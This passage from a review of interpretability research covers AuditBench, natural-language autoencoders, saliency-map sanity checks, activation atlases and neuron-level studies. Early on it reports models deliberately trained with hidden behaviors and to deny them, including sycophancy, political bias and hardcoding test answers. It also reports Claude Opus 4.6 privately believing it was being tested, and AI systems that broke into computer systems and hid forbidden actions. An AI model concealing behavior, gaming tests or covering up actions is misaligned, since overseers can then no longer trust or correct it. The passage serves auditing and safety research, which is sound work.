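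Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behavior through either sample conversations or documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other, which made 56 models in total. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

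With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without examining the network's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for a text, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that read or alter activations were less useful. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

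Part of the problem was how the agent used its tools. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into features that are easier for people to interpret. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to tests, the autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The autoencoder was much more helpful in another case, where the agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with it, compared with 1 of 16 without it.

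These results seriously challenge the idea that auditors should rely mainly on interpretability, but they do not settle the question. Several of the tools read activations from only 50 general prompts, so they could easily miss a behavior that appears only in special circumstances. A more capable agent might also make better use of the same evidence. However, Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviors added by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge on their own, so real audits could be harder.

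More recent tools show activations as text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. The reconstruction succeeds only if the description carries enough information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods, which was sensible because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. On a separate auditing benchmark, agents with this tool did better than agents without it. In 2018 Olah and his colleagues avoided describing features in words because words lose detail, but a sentence can express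 a belief about being tested far more easily than a picture can.

Auditors can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself, an approach that Olah's team was already developing in 2019. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after additional training and found that the differences help an auditor discover hidden behaviors. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

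The largest interpretability teams have moved away from explaining whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favors research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

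Lindsey gives two reasons for interpretability research beyond checking models before release. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss what a model is planning. AI systems have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text to help monitor its models in operation, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

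## Tests of the visualizations and attribution methods since October 2018

In October 2018, seven months after "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" appeared, another group, mostly at Google Brain, published a way to test whether a saliency map depends at all on the network it is meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, so a map that resembles its output can look convincing without explaining anything about the network.

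### Saliency maps from networks that have learned nothing

Their first test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the method's new map with its original one after each step. If a method shows what the network has learned, its map should change as the learned weights are replaced. The largest network they used was Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, which they randomized in 17 steps.

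For the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorized arbitrary labels and can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They ran this test on small networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

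Plain gradients, the method Simonyan and colleagues had used, passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which averages the gradients of each channel in the last convolutional layer over all positions and multiplies the channel's activations by the result. Guided BackProp failed. It calculates gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each rectifier, which makes its maps cleaner and more attractive. Those maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps together, also failed.

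The results for gradient-times-input and integrated gradients were less clear-cut. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores also stayed similar. But when the ranking included the scores' signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Anyone judging the maps by eye would have thought the explanation was intact.

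This happens because each score is the pixel's value multiplied by the gradient. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient. The digit therefore stands out even when the gradients for the pen strokes are random.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the results depend on the task. A digit image contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both produce a map that highlights it, even if the method is sensitive to the network. Photographs with a single object in the middle could cause the same problem. They therefore designed tasks for which they knew the right map. In one, each image contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted only the espresso when applied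 to a network trained on such pairs to about 77 percent accuracy, but highlighted both photographs when applied to a random network.

Yona and Greenfeld compared only Guided BackProp and plain gradients, using only the test with random weights. They showed that Guided BackProp can respond to what a network has learned. This finding is little help with an ordinary photograph of one bird, because the map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. They accepted that a useful method has to depend on the network, but thought the test might be too weak to show which method is better.

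### What this means for attribution to hidden layers

The attribution formula in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" is gradient-times-input with activations in place of pixels. The experiments on pixels do not show whether the activation version has the same fault.

GradCAM's result is encouraging because GradCAM is similar to the 2018 attribution formula. Carter, whose activation atlases use that formula, describes it as similar to GradCAM but without averaging the gradients over positions. However, on one of Adebayo and colleagues' measures, which compares the structure of two pictures, GradCAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed. GradCAM also works on the last convolutional layer. In GoogLeNet's last such layer, mixed5b, activations have a linear relation to the logits, so activation times gradient is each neuron's exact contribution.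 The puppy and kitten example uses mixed4d, which has several more layers between it and the logits.

Randomizing only the layers above mixed4d would leave its activations unchanged, and positions with strong activations would still tend to get large positive or negative scores. A heatmap showing only the size of the scores could therefore look right even though those layers were random. A ranking of channels by how much they raise or lower a class's logit is probably more trustworthy, because it uses the signs of the scores, which changed quickly in the experiments on pixels.

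The problem extends beyond saliency maps. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) cite reports that attribution, sparse autoencoders, and even methods that test causes have produced plausible explanations of random networks. They compare these results to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against specific alternatives.

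### Predicting mistakes from an activation atlas

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to predict a mistake and then check whether the network makes that mistake. Carter and four co-authors did this in 2019 with activation atlases of GoogLeNet.

To make an atlas, the researchers ran a million random ImageNet training photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activations at a single random position in each. Each recording was a list of numbers, with around 500 entries in a middle layer. The UMAP algorithm arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers drew a grid over the map, averaged the lists in each cell, and made a feature visualization of each average. They labeled each cell with the class it supported most, using the activation-times-gradient formula averaged over the cell.

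In the atlas for mixed4c, animal heads in one corner are followed by fur, legs and bare ground, and then gradually by beaches and open water. In mixed4d, the activations that support "fireboat" form separate clusters for windows, cranes and water.

The researchers also made atlases that compare two classes, with the activations sorted by how much more they support one than the other. In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", something like a baseball appeared on the shark's side. The network seemed to use one detector for both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class changed to "great white shark", and with a bigger baseball it changed to "baseball". Other comparisons suggested that noodles were evidence for "wok" over "frying pan", and that the network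 recognized scuba divers' air tanks with detectors it also used for steam locomotives.

The researchers then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the classification to the intended class in about two in five images, or about half if the researchers could choose the best corner and size for each image. They also compared the patches with patches of random noise to check that they weren't simply covering up evidence for the original class. OpenAI puts the success rate at 45 percent for noodles and as high as 93 percent for some other patches.

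This is some of the best evidence for the 2018 methods, because people formed a hypothesis from the pictures and attributions and then changed the input to test it. It also supports the attribution scores to some extent. The noodles lay closer to the middle of their atlas than the other examples, which means they favored one class less strongly, and they lowered the original class's score less.

Still, the researchers chose examples that worked. Carter notes that many comparisons reveal no patch that works, that the team tested only one network, and that patches a program designs to fool a network are far more reliable. The team did not compare its patches with guesses by people who had never seen an atlas. Hardly anyone would guess that adding a baseball makes the network label an image a shark, but many people might guess that adding noodles makes it label an image a wok.

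The atlases have more serious limits for auditing. They show only combinations of activations that occur in the sampled photographs, so they may not show a fault that only an unusual image triggers. The layout can change a lot with the algorithm's settings, and it is too hard to tell what has changed between two slightly different networks by comparing their atlases.

### Can people predict what a neuron responds to?

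Controlled tests of this kind came later for feature visualizations. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen tested whether feature visualizations help people predict a channel's activations. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a GoogLeNet channel and nine that have the opposite effect, then had to choose which of two new photographs activates the channel strongly. The example images were either feature visualizations, made by the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, or ordinary photographs.

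In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 percent of the time with feature visualizations and 92 percent with photographs. Without examples, they did little better than chance. With photographs they were also more confident and, when they were right, almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 72 percent of the time with feature visualizations and 91 percent with photographs. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who did not. Using especially interpretable channels, mostly ones that Olah's team had singled out, did not make a significant difference either.

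These figures are for participants who saw nine examples of each kind, whereas a semantic dictionary shows one picture per channel. With one example, participants were right about 65 percent of the time with a feature visualization and 73 percent with a photograph. That is better than guessing, but a weak basis for reading a dictionary with hundreds of entries.

Photographs may have had an advantage because the images in the questions were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues fairly reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on real images. But the experiment does not test whether feature visualizations are better at helping people tell causes from coincidences. Someone who mistakes a tower detector for a sky detector will usually still choose the right photograph. They would choose wrongly only with an unusual picture, such as a tower indoors, and the experiment was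 not designed to include such pictures.

A 2021 study by some of the same researchers also found feature visualizations helpful, but no more helpful than photographs. In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable and can be misleading.

### Do better models have clearer concepts?

Olah's hopes for interpretability depended partly on how easy models would be to interpret as they improved. According to evhub's 2019 account, Olah thought that weak models use confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones. He had found GoogLeNet easier to interpret than the older AlexNet, and expected models to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached roughly human ability. He expected their concepts to become increasingly alien after that.

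*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine image networks with the same kind of experiment. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some of the others were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons and channels, and about 76,000 of the answers passed the quality checks.

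With photographs as examples, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Feature visualizations were less helpful than photographs for every network where the researchers tested them. They worked better on a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, though not significantly better than on GoogLeNet.

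This counts against Olah's prediction but not against his original observation, since AlexNet was not among the nine. The researchers also measured how closely each network's decisions matched people's, and more human-like networks were not easier to interpret. That weakens one possible defense of the prediction, that the newer networks had already passed human ability and reached the alien stage. A better defense is that the researchers tested one neuron at a time, and larger networks may have clear concepts spread over several neurons.

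For two of the networks, the researchers also made the task harder by using less extreme photographs in the questions, beginning with ones from around the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were feature visualizations. So a feature visualization may describe only the strongest 1 percent or so of a channel's responses. An auditor would also need to know about the weaker responses if they affect the network's answers.

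### Single neurons again

By 2023 many interpretability researchers had stopped studying single neurons. Anthropic (2023) wrote that neurons were not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to unrelated things, and it used sparse autoencoders to look for better units. Several groups returned to neurons in 2026.

Cammarata's work is the most relevant to the 2018 article because he retrained GoogLeNet itself. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, which weak tools made look worse. He applied later improvements in network design without changing the network's size or training data, and found that 99 to 100 percent of those neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly understandable. A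 small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has neurons for many specific kinds of car.

These findings agree with Zimmermann and colleagues that a network's size does not determine how interpretable it is. They are harder to reconcile on architecture, because several of the nine networks had newer designs than GoogLeNet, yet the participants did not find them clearer. This is possibly because Cammarata studied his networks at length, whereas the participants had 18 example images and a few seconds. His results also concern mainly the last layer, where the original network was at its worst, while the experiment sampled neurons from many layers. The cleanest test would be to run the Tübingen experiment on his retrained networks.

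Cammarata also revisited a circuit, a group of connected neurons, that he and Olah had used in 2020 as evidence that networks store features among unrelated neurons. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog detectors. He now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination to recover the car, so the network was not storing it there.

Most of the other evidence comes from language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting strong positive and strong negative activations separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He calls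 these figures rough because they depend on what counts as one function and on the minimum activation strength included.

His colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire took more formal measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of another Qwen model and describe each in words. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. Text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, or word fragments. Writing such text is close to what feature visualization does for images, but here the researchers had the advantage of also checking predictions against ordinary text. However, random text is an easy comparison, and the Tübingen results show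 that accuracy can drop quickly on harder ones.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, beyond about the 97th percentile on either side. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the specialized parts of the model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. If image networks work similarly, it matters less that feature visualizations describe only strong responses, but it still matters somewhat, because people already did badly at the 99th percentile, well inside the range where neurons have most of their effect.

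inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number of neurons per token, however, rose about twentyfold. For someone trying to follow a computation, the number is what counts, so larger models may be harder to understand even if each neuron is clear.

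Anthropic's researchers looked at what neurons do as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that responds to both the writer of the Gospel of John and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", though the inputs look unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

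The words "at once" matter because a neuron could pass this test and still represent one thing in one text and something unrelated in another, as unit 55 in GoogLeNet appeared to do with cats and cars. A semantic dictionary would then be misleading even if every neuron passed. Language models also have different architectures from GoogLeNet, and their neurons can have negative activations, which GoogLeNet's cannot. Evidence from their neurons can therefore make the 2018 premise more plausible but cannot confirm it for image networks. It better supports combining visualization with attribution, because what activates the "John" neuron makes sense only when considered with the neuron's effect on the output.
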